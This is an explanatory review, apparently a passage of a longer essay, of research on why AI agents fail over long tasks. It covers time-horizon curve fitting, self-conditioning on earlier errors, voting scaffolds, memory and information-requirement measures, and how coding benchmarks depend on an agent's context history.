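The choice of curve matters for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Much of this variation came from a handful of failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A logistic curve can't easily fit occasional failures on trivial tasks, so they make it shallower everywhere, which lengthens the estimated 50% horizon.

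Rare failures of this kind could also make the hazard seem to fall. Suppose an agent fails 2% of six-second tasks because it misreads the question or gives its answer in the wrong format. That is a hazard of about 12 failures per hour, and an agent with a constant hazard that high would almost never finish an hour-long task. A Weibull curve fitted to both short and long tasks would therefore show a steep drop in hazard. But the risk of misreading the question may arise only once per task, whatever the task's length, in which case the drop would not show how agents handle long work.

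Errors in the human times could have a similar effect. METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks are therefore assigned the wrong length, which blurs the difference between short and long tasks and makes the curve shallower. METR's rough correction for these errors cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stressed how uncertain the correction was.

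### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All the named curves assume that difficulty for AI rises smoothly with human time. In a January note, METR (2026) said that a spline, a flexible curve that takes its shape from the data, would be better in principle, but that METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. In October, Nguyen and Fithian dealt with this shortage by fitting one spline for all 26 AI systems together. Each system had its own ability level, but all shared one curve for converting human time into difficulty.

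On METR's suite, the curve of success rate against task length was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere (with time on a logarithmic scale). Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. If the error rate per human minute were constant, an agent that passed 90% of two-minute tasks would pass only about 21% of 30-minute tasks, since 0.9^15 = 0.21. These figures are illustrative, but the gap is too large to be explained by a slightly wrong choice of curve, so no single error rate per human minute holds across the suite.

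One possible reason is that people spend much of the extra time on things that are easy for an agent, such as typing or looking up syntax. The tasks in this range might also happen to be similarly difficult. The spline cannot show which explanation is right, because it too compares different tasks.

The new fits scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two versions give nearly the same curves. The flat stretch therefore gives reason to doubt a universal error rate, but it has little effect on estimates for the latest models in the data. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, at task lengths beyond those in the suite.

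### What repeated runs can add

METR's repeated runs of each task contain information that the curves leave out. Zhao's method uses these runs to look for a change in hazard within tasks, even when some tasks are much riskier than others.

The idea is to compare doing a one-hour task twice with doing a two-hour task once. If the hazard within each task is constant, both carry the same total risk. In the invented example above, the agent succeeds on both runs of the same one-hour task 41.9% of the time, which equals its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard fell during a task, the two-hour task would be easier than two one-hour runs, because the agent would go through the riskier opening only once. If the hazard rose, the two-hour task would be harder.

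Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any version of the analysis. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a decline, which is weaker than evidence against one. When Zhao compared runs started at different times, to avoid faults that runs launched together might share, the hazard instead appeared to rise for all five leading models in the 2025 data and for three of the five that could be tested in the 2026 data.

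The result for the 2026 data depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise in hazard. The method also assumes that long tasks mix safer and riskier work in the same proportions as short ones. If METR's longer tasks are harder from the first minute, the test will show a rising hazard even if the agent is no more likely to fail at the end of a task than at the beginning.

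Reading these curves as the history of a single task also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as the same hour's work would be on its own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the model used two lists of numbers to work out each value from the one before. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

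A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on problems of 48 and 96 steps. For both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the effect. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the result may not apply to strong agents working on software. But a ten-hour software task may well start with more files and longer instructions than a one-hour task, which could make even its first steps harder. Zhao shows that such an effect generally can't be detected from results scored only at the end of a task. The same pass rates could equally come from an agent whose errors become more frequent as it goes on.

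## Does accuracy per step stay constant when the plan is supplied?

Scoring every step as well as the finished task solves part of this problem. If all the steps are equally hard, a rising error rate can't be due to later steps being harder. Sinha and colleagues designed such a task and gave the models the plan and every fact they needed, so a model could go wrong only in carrying out the plan.

### A running sum

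The model first reads a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their values, adds them to a running total and reports the result. The words act as the plan because they determine what the model looks up and in what order. The dictionary is the same size for every run, so a long run doesn't start with more text than a short one.

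In one short run from the paper, the model gets two words per turn. The dictionary includes alarm (88), coach (−31), doubt (−64) and cable (−32).

| Turn | Words | Calculation | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 0 + 88 − 31 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | 57 − 64 − 32 | −39 |

If the model had answered 58 on the first turn and −38 on the second, its second total would be wrong, but it would have updated its previous answer correctly. Sinha and colleagues therefore measure both turn accuracy and task accuracy. Turn accuracy checks each answer against the one before, so the second turn counts as correct. Task accuracy requires every answer so far to be right. It cannot rise during a run, so turn accuracy better shows whether the model is getting worse at the work.

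If turn accuracy stayed constant at p, task accuracy would fall to a target s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, as in the earlier formula. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would also give a tenfold gain for stricter targets, moving the 80% horizon from about 22 steps to about 223.

### Accuracy falls during a run

The first experiments used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

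Measured turn accuracy declined as the runs went on. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns. To fall to 50% by turn 15 at a constant rate, Qwen3-32B would have needed a turn accuracy of no more than about 95.5%, which is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect first turn. Larger models declined more slowly and lasted longer. Taking a majority vote over several answers from Gemma3-12B helped only slightly, so averaging out random slips probably doesn't fully explain the larger models' advantage.

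Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the step separately. The models stayed nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding two numbers unrelated to earlier turns. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given each number and only had to add it to their running total, and faster when they also had to look up the number. The decline therefore came mainly from keeping a total up to date while doing something else. Some of the recorded mistakes were formatting errors, especially for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote out the whole sum when the instructions allowed only the answer.

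### Mistakes in the history

Turn accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes, and in an ordinary run both happen at once. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from those answers, since the length stays the same.

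Both effects occurred. Given an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But wrong answers in the history lowered even these models' accuracy, and more wrong answers lowered it further.

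This is self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong answers probably continues with another wrong answer. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples. Larger models are better at that, which may be why their size doesn't protect them from self-conditioning.

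Self-conditioning can't explain why the flawless runs ended so soon, though, because a model's record contains no mistakes until it makes its first one. The early drop in task accuracy must have other causes, such as the growing length of the conversation. Self-conditioning affects only what happens after the first mistake, so it matters more in ordinary agent work than in a task that one error ruins. An agent can usually undo an edit to the wrong file, but not if that mistake makes it likely to commit several more.

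An agent may have everything it needs for a step and still be more likely to get it wrong because of what else is in its record. Its error rate per step then depends partly on what has built up in the record, so a test made up of fresh, single steps will underestimate that rate.

Gemma3-12B did better on the running sum when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This works because the model needs to carry forward only the latest total. In a debugging job, deleting most of the record would also delete the list of fixes that had already failed. Asking models to check their previous total on every turn was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

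### Reasoning models

Some models can reason, writing out intermediate work before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

The paper offers two possible reasons. These models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results and may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The test software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have treated each turn as a new problem. Their written reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Asking the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, so writing out the work is probably not enough.

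Sinha and colleagues tested error injection on only one family of reasoning models. For the leading models of 2025, they measured the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six. As an illustration, if accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4's about one in 1,900. The single-turn test doesn't measure how either model would respond to a long record of its own mistakes.

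### Evidence from 2026

No one appears to have published a rerun of the running sum on the leading models of late 2026. In the closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave a 400-step ledger to an older model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before.

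The three parts behaved differently, which a single figure for accuracy per step would not show. The model never got the counter wrong in 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps. Its error rate at addition stayed roughly level, but its error rate at recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. That rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, although this left just five late errors in each of two sets of runs.

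Serval then changed one counter value in the model's history so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. This harm differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. It correctly added one each time, so every later value was also ten too high.

The evidence from agents that use tools is more varied. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for cases where an early mistake led to more mistakes of the same kind. They estimated that these cases made up roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation). These are rough judgments, and an agent may repeat a failed action simply because it can't find a better one.

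Experiments that edit an agent's history are more convincing. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), inserting failed actions and their error messages into ALFWorld histories lowered success by about six percentage points compared with matched runs with unedited histories. A failed action may leave the simulated house unchanged, so the text alone can lower success. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the history, whatever the error message said.

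*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in repeated runs of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. After a call that strayed from the usual path, an agent's next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray too, with the model and the task held constant. The paper also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which every model broke down in some runs. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up.

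Scaffolds should not necessarily delete every mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each took over a half-finished job in which another model had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. The researchers saved 319 such situations and edited the history in different ways before letting the new model continue.

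The models got 66% of upcoming entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content. The researchers also tried rewriting the history so that the correct value seemed to have been entered already, while the plan still held the wrong one. The models then got 44% right, compared with 50% when the mistake was left visible. The note and the rewritten history both contained the correct value, but only the note showed that something still needed fixing.

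In the running sum, a mistake exists only in the record, so deleting it does no harm. An agent's mistakes usually also change something outside the record, so deleting them from the record can make the two disagree. They can also disagree without any editing. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their saved situations, the original agents declared 1,074 jobs finished. In 393 of those jobs, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's own tool had confirmed as successfully entered. Their experiment doesn't strictly measure self-conditioning, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 read another model's mistakes rather than their own.

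### A million steps without an error

If each step needs only a small part of the record, a scaffold can discard the rest. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied an extreme form of this idea to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

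Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a language model for every move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call.

The software also made several calls for the same move and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. Suppose that each call is right with probability p, and that all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

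p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, which is about what Meyerson and colleagues saw for answers of normal length, the system would have practically no chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

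The error rate per move also stayed about the same when the puzzle had more disks, unlike the error rate per step in the running sum. The design explains much of this stability, because the millionth call gives the model no more to read than the first and includes no earlier reasoning or rejected answers that could influence its answer.

### A few hard moves

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones have to swap places by sliding and jumping. With n checkers of each colour, the shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 13 of each colour need only 195 moves. The models again received the strategy, and each call again dealt with a single move.

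On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 of each colour. When they made these errors, both models usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly. Typically, o4-mini left one letter out of a long row of identical letters, while GPT-5.2 added an extra one.

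An invented example shows why the spread of errors matters. Suppose two models each average 99.7% accuracy over 195 moves. One has the same small error rate on every move and finishes about 55% of the time. The other is perfect on 194 moves but has only a 40% chance of getting the last one right, so it finishes 40% of the time. By the voting formula above, requiring a lead of three votes would raise the first model's success rate to almost 100% but lower the second's to about 23%, because the wrong answer usually wins the vote on the hard move.

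Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. A call that receives only the current position can't detect that an earlier call dropped a checker. Their method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. If several calls return different next moves, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The software counts votes across these overlapping plans, using only the ones that match the moves already made. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle with each method.

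| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

LEAD was expensive. At 13 checkers of each colour it used about 15 times as much text as a single call per move.

The results for GPT-5.2 also show that earlier work in the context can help. With 15 checkers of each colour, the model got its hardest move right 50% of the time when that was the first move it had to produce. This rose to 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé describe this tendency to stay correct after a correct start as a positive form of self-conditioning. A scaffold that discards the whole record to protect a model from its mistakes therefore also removes the benefit of its correct work.

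The hard moves differed a good deal between models, so combining models might get past some of them. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers, which would remove the long rows of identical letters, but they did not test this. If numbering worked, the obstacle would have been the way the puzzle was written down.

### Which work can be split up?

Each move in these puzzles depends on the one before, so the tasks do have accumulated-state dependence. But all the model needs from earlier moves is the current position, which has a short description that never gets longer. The strategy also tells the model how to find the answer at each step, and software can check whether answers from different calls match exactly.

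Some ordinary work comes close to this. A payroll run could pass forward a running total and the number of the next employee. A program that converts thousands of files to a new format by a fixed rule needs little more than a list of the files it has finished. Pushkin and Abbé mention restructuring code and translating mathematical proofs into formal language as tasks where the overall plan is often simple or already given.

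Work is harder to split up when nobody knows in advance which details will matter. In a long debugging job, an odd test result from the first hour may not seem important until the sixth. Someone, or some program, has to choose what each call passes to the next, and if they leave out that result, voting can't recover it. Meyerson and colleagues don't settle which tasks are hard to split. They got promising early results on multiplying large numbers when the models divided up the problem themselves, but multiplication has well-known rules for breaking it into parts, which debugging lacks.

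### When agents make their own plans

Wang and colleagues studied failures on tasks where nobody supplied the plan. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the operating-system and database tasks by adding steps that the agent could not skip, and the website and robot tasks by joining several independent tasks.

On most of these tasks, success held steady or fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a few additions for web agents and later for agents working on operating systems and databases. The robot tasks became much harder almost at once. If every addition involved the same number of steps, a constant error rate would cut success by the same proportion each time, which would not produce this pattern. But the additions varied in size, and the longer sets contained new tasks,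 so the sharp drop may partly reflect harder work.

Wang and colleagues then used a language model to label the failures. They attributed 72.5% to what happened while the agent was working, including misread instructions, bad plans and the build-up of earlier errors, and the other 27.5% to the agent's design, including limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. On a sample of 40 failures, the labels agreed closely with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Two human experts agreed with each other somewhat less, at 0.61.

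These figures don't give the shares of stepwise errors and memory failures. The larger group includes the build-up of earlier errors, which depends on what the agent did before, and the smaller group includes false assumptions, which an agent can make on its first step. Planning errors were especially common, but the labels alone can't show how many of those agents would have planned well if they had still had an earlier instruction in view. Finding out would require removing the information an agent needs, or giving it back, and checking whether the plan changes.

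## Can lost information be separated from faulty computation?

In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) hid earlier results from models that could do the calculations. They then ran a restoration test, giving the models the exact results they lacked to see whether that alone repaired their errors.

### How much does an agent need to keep?

An agent rarely needs everything it has seen. It can discard the individual numbers in a list if it will only have to report their total, but it has to keep them if it might have to report any one of them.

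Mehrotra and colleagues turn this idea into a measure, the execution information requirement (EIR). Stop a task partway through and list every history that could have led to that point. Put two histories in the same group if they call for the same future answers, whatever inputs come next. If there are N groups, the requirement is:

EIR = log₂ N bits

The agent's memory has to differ between histories from different groups. If two such histories left the agent with identical memories, it would respond identically to the same future inputs, and for some input one of those responses would be wrong. Histories within a group can leave the agent with the same memory.

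The paper's example is an agent fixing a timezone bug. The agent has explored the code, and there are six possible histories of what it looked at. It now only has to name the file to edit and decide whether the code should return a time with a timezone attached ("aware") or without one ("naive"). Two of the histories lead to dates.py and "aware", so they belong to the same group even though the agent looked at different things. A third leads to dates.py and "naive", so it belongs to another group. The six histories produce four different pairs of answers. Since log₂ 4 = 2, the agent has to carry forward two bits of information, however much code it has read.

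This measures accumulated-state dependence at a given point in a task, which can be small even after a very long history. In the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, it never exceeds about 32 bits, because there are only 3^20 legal positions (an illustrative calculation). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) proves a related result about the summaries that scaffolds write when a context window fills up. The shortest summary that is sufficient to answer a set of questions is as long as the shortest message that would let someone who never saw the history answer them equally well.

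The requirement is a minimum for getting every possible case right, so it doesn't predict how often a particular agent will fail. Calculating it also takes a full list of possible histories and their correct answers, which nobody has for a real debugging job.

### Limiting what the model can see

Mehrotra and colleagues therefore built LACUNA, a program that generates artificial tasks and their correct answers. Each task is a dependency graph in which a step combines a new input with the results of earlier steps.

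In the version called Stepwise Sum, the model receives a new number at each of 64 steps, plus the labels of two of its previous 16 answers. It adds the three numbers and reports the last four digits of the total. It learns which two answers it needs only when the step arrives, so it has to keep all 16 available. Each answer has 10,000 possible values, so keeping all 16 takes 16 × log₂ 10,000, or about 213 bits.

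The scaffold makes a new call to the model at every step and shows it only its most recent answers, up to a set limit. Lowering the limit changes what the model can see without changing the arithmetic it has to do.

A control run with every eligible answer visible shows whether the model can do the computation. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 got every sum right. An older model, GPT-4.1 Mini, got only 4% right, but scored 100% with a calculator. Its problem was arithmetic, so Mehrotra and colleagues left it out of the memory tests on this task.

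The table shows how the three stronger models did as the limit fell. In Store–Recall, the model alternates between storing a number it is given and recalling a stored number by its label. The storing steps are easy, so a model that failed every recall would still score 50%.

| Recent answers visible | Stepwise Sum | Store–Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 29% | 88% |
| 8 | 16% | 77% |
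| 4 | 9% | 67% |

The stronger models did almost as badly at Stepwise Sum with only four answers visible as GPT-4.1 Mini did with all of them visible. The stronger models failed because they could no longer see earlier answers they needed, whereas GPT-4.1 Mini made arithmetic errors.

A model can carry on with a calculation even when an input is missing. In one run with four answers visible, step 7 needed the answers from steps 1 and 5, but the answer from step 1 was no longer visible. The correct result was 6392. GPT-5.6 replied 3090 without indicating any problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same number, so both models probably left the missing value out of the sum. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the value was missing but carried on anyway.

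### Giving the missing result back

The main restoration test used Store–Recall. The model could have to recall any number stored in the previous eight steps, but it saw only its latest four results. Whenever it had to recall a number it could no longer see, the researchers added the missing number, an irrelevant number of the same length, or nothing. They ran each condition 12 times, with four models and three versions of the task.

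With the missing number restored, all four models got 100% of the affected recalls right. With the irrelevant number added instead, they got 0% right, so the improvement didn't come merely from having extra text. With nothing added, they occasionally guessed correctly and got an average of 11.3% right.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the missing number in Store–Recall is the answer, so the model only has to copy it. The models probably copied the irrelevant number too, which would explain why they did worse when given that number than when given nothing.

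A second test avoids this problem. In Stepwise Maximum, the model has to report the largest of its earlier results, so it still has to compare them after the researchers restore a missing value. The three stronger models scored 64% with nothing added, 71% with irrelevant numbers added and 100% with the missing ones restored. The scores without restoration are fairly high because a missing number often isn't the largest and so doesn't affect the answer.

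### Errors passed on to later steps

Restoring a value at one step doesn't explain all the errors in a run, because later steps may use answers that are already wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues sort wrong answers into three kinds:

- A computation error is a wrong answer from a model that had the correct inputs.
- A missing-input error occurs when the model can't get an earlier result that the step needs.
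- A passed-on error occurs when the model calculates correctly from an earlier answer that was wrong.

They find passed-on errors by redoing each calculation with the model's own earlier answers, much as Sinha and colleagues did to measure turn accuracy. The wrong counter values in Serval's experiment were passed on in this way, not caused by self-conditioning.

In one 64-step run of Stepwise Sum, with 12 answers visible, the model got the first 13 steps right. At step 14 it needed an answer that it could no longer see, and by the end it had given 45 wrong answers. Of these, 19 came from missing inputs and 26 from earlier wrong answers. The model made no computation errors, but an estimate of its stepwise reliability based on its 19 correct answers would be only 30%.

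That is only one run, but the broader results are consistent with it. In all 27 Stepwise Sum runs with restricted memory, the first error came at the first step with a missing input. With eight answers visible, about 36% of answers should have been correct if missing inputs were the only cause of errors, but the models got 16%.

The same loss does much less harm in Store–Recall, where no later step depends on a recalled number. So how badly an agent does when information goes missing depends on how many later steps use each result, as well as on how much information the task requires.

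### Enough room, but the wrong contents

An agent can have enough storage and still lose what it needs. In another Stepwise Sum experiment, the memory had room for 16 answers, exactly the number that a step might use. One version kept the latest 16. The other discarded whichever answer had gone unused the longest, a common rule in computing. That rule works badly here because it can discard an answer that no step has used yet but the next step may well need, while keeping a recently used answer that is now too old for any step to need.

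| What the memory kept | Accuracy | Steps with a missing input, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 16 answers | 93.4% | 0 |
| 16 most recently used answers | 41.0% | 13.3 |
| 20 most recently used answers | 44.1% | 5.7 |
| 32 most recently used answers | 92.5% | 0 |
| 16 most recently used, with missing answers restored | 93.4% | 13.3 |
| 16 most recently used, with irrelevant answers added | 44.4% | 13.3 |

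This is the most convincing restoration test because the model still had to do the addition, and restoring the missing answers closed the whole gap between the two rules.

Some mistakes remained when the memory kept the latest 16 answers. The average and spread across the nine runs imply that eight runs were perfect and that the ninth contained two computation errors, which led to about 36 more wrong answers. A passed-on error can therefore start with an arithmetic mistake as well as a lost input, so you have to trace it to its source to know what to fix.

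Letting the model decide what to keep had mixed results. On Store–Recall, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66% under the most-recently-used rule and 76% when it managed its own notes. GPT-5.6 improved by a similar amount, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 62% to 44%. Storing results as labelled records instead of free text helped more consistently. With the rule held fixed, it raised accuracy by 26 to 33 percentage points for all four models.

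An agent may also be able to recalculate a lost result, although it may first have to rebuild the results that went into it. In 88 trials, Mehrotra and colleagues had models choose which earlier results to read while software did the arithmetic. The models succeeded in 69 trials, always with the fewest possible reads. In the other 19, they stopped before they had read enough.

LACUNA's three-way split is clean because each step names the results it needs. In ordinary text, a model has to work out which facts are current. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions about long chat histories, with all the relevant passages in its context. The model got 36 wrong, and the paper attributes 16 of those to losing track of the current state. Turning on reasoning for a set of 50 questions fixed three errors and introduced seven. In state-tracking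 errors, the information is present and the later reasoning may be sound, but the model has misunderstood the situation.

### Information demand in real software tasks

Real software work doesn't come with a list of dependencies, so Mehrotra and colleagues wrote a second program, VESTIGE, to estimate them from the logs of finished runs. It records which files an agent read before each edit, then works backwards from the files the official fix changes. At each point in the run, it adds up the file contents the agent had already seen and would use later on the way to those files. The highest total, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), is the run's peak information demand.

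The researchers applied VESTIGE to 72,562 runs from three collections. One was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports in which hidden tests check each fix. Peak demand on this benchmark averaged about 9,000 tokens, and the nine models filled on average between 1% and 16% of their context windows.

If agents often failed because a task gave them too much to keep track of, runs with higher demand should have failed more often. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this in 3,592 runs by one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in the OpenHands scaffold. After they adjusted for run length, each doubling of peak demand was associated with 2.2% higher odds of failure. When they also adjusted for task difficulty, estimated from other runs, the figure fell to 1.6% (odds ratio 1.016, 95% confidence interval 0.992 to 1.041, p = 0.191). The interval includes 1, which would mean no association.

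The same runs show that the effect of task difficulty can easily be mistaken for the effect of lost information. In each run, the scaffold had truncated the display of a long file, hiding a line that the official fix changes. Agents that saw the line later, before they edited the file, solved 48.5% of their tasks, compared with 35.8% for agents that never saw it. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which tasks the agents were attempting.

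The lack of an association doesn't rule out memory failures, though. VESTIGE counts only the information that an agent later used. An agent that forgot about a file and never returned to it would have a low measured demand, even if forgetting the file caused it to fail.

The analysis of rereading comes closer to measuring this kind of forgetting. In 4,987 runs on SWE-bench Verified, Mehrotra and colleagues measured how often agents went back to a file as the amount of text since they last read it grew. For files that the official fix changes, the rate fell more steeply in failed runs. Each doubling of the amount of text lowered the rate by an extra 4.9%, relative to successful runs and to other files (a rate ratio of 0.951, p = 0.020). Between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, the extra drop adds up to about 18%.

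Failed software agents may have lost track of files they had read long before, but a low rate of rereading isn't clear evidence of this. An agent that remembers a file well has no need to open it again. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug early on has little reason to return to the right file, so the bad diagnosis could cause both the failure and the lack of rereading. The restoration test avoids this problem because the researchers chose which runs got the missing value and changed nothing else, whereas nobody controlled which software agents reread a file.

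*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehrotra and colleagues adjusted for length, but they couldn't adjust for everything that makes a failing run long. When they measured each run only up to its last edit, to exclude aimless work at the end, the association was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

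### How much do coding benchmarks depend on earlier work?

Deleting part of an agent's record is a better test than watching what it rereads, because the researchers control what goes missing. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested two scaffolds this way on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One scaffold, Trae agent, solved about 75 tasks with its full record and 70 when the researchers deleted every tool output two turns after it appeared, a drop small enough that it could be chance. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) had found a similar result when they hid outputs more than ten turns old. Only one of their five model set-ups did significantly worse, falling from 40.4% to 36.4%.

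The agents needed at least some of the information in the old outputs and could get it again by reopening a file. In the runs without those outputs, Trae agent took 73% more turns, and the share of its reads that repeated earlier ones was 4.6 times as high. When Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted only some outputs, chosen at random, agents generally went back for the deleted ones 1.5 to five times as often as for the ones they still had. When the researchers deleted the agent's reasoning and commands as well, the number of solved tasks fell to 43.

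SWE-bench Verified also uses little of the context window. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that runs by models such as GPT-5-nano typically stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, a small fraction of what many current models can hold.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what an agent needs is in its files and how much is only in its record. They took tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway, and had a new run finish the task with only as many actions as the original had left. Some of the new runs got a summary a tenth as long as the original record. The table gives their success rates, averaged over the 12 models that wrote the summaries.

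| How far the original run had got | Coding: original files, no record | Coding: edited files, no record | Coding: edited files and summary | Web search: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49% | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| 50% | 36% | 58% | 73% | 43% |
| 75% | 16% | 72% | 86% | 35% |

In the coding tasks, most of the useful history was in the files. When an agent inherited the edited code three-quarters of the way through a task, with no information about how it had been produced, it still finished 72% of the time. Adding the summary raised this by 14 percentage points. In the web searches, the agent's findings existed only in its record, and replacing that record with a summary did more harm the later it happened. Some runs may have failed only because they reached the limit on actions, so all these figures are somewhat pessimistic.

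Coding benchmarks therefore do depend on accumulated state, but a high score mainly shows that an agent can recover information from files. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can retain information that nobody wrote down.

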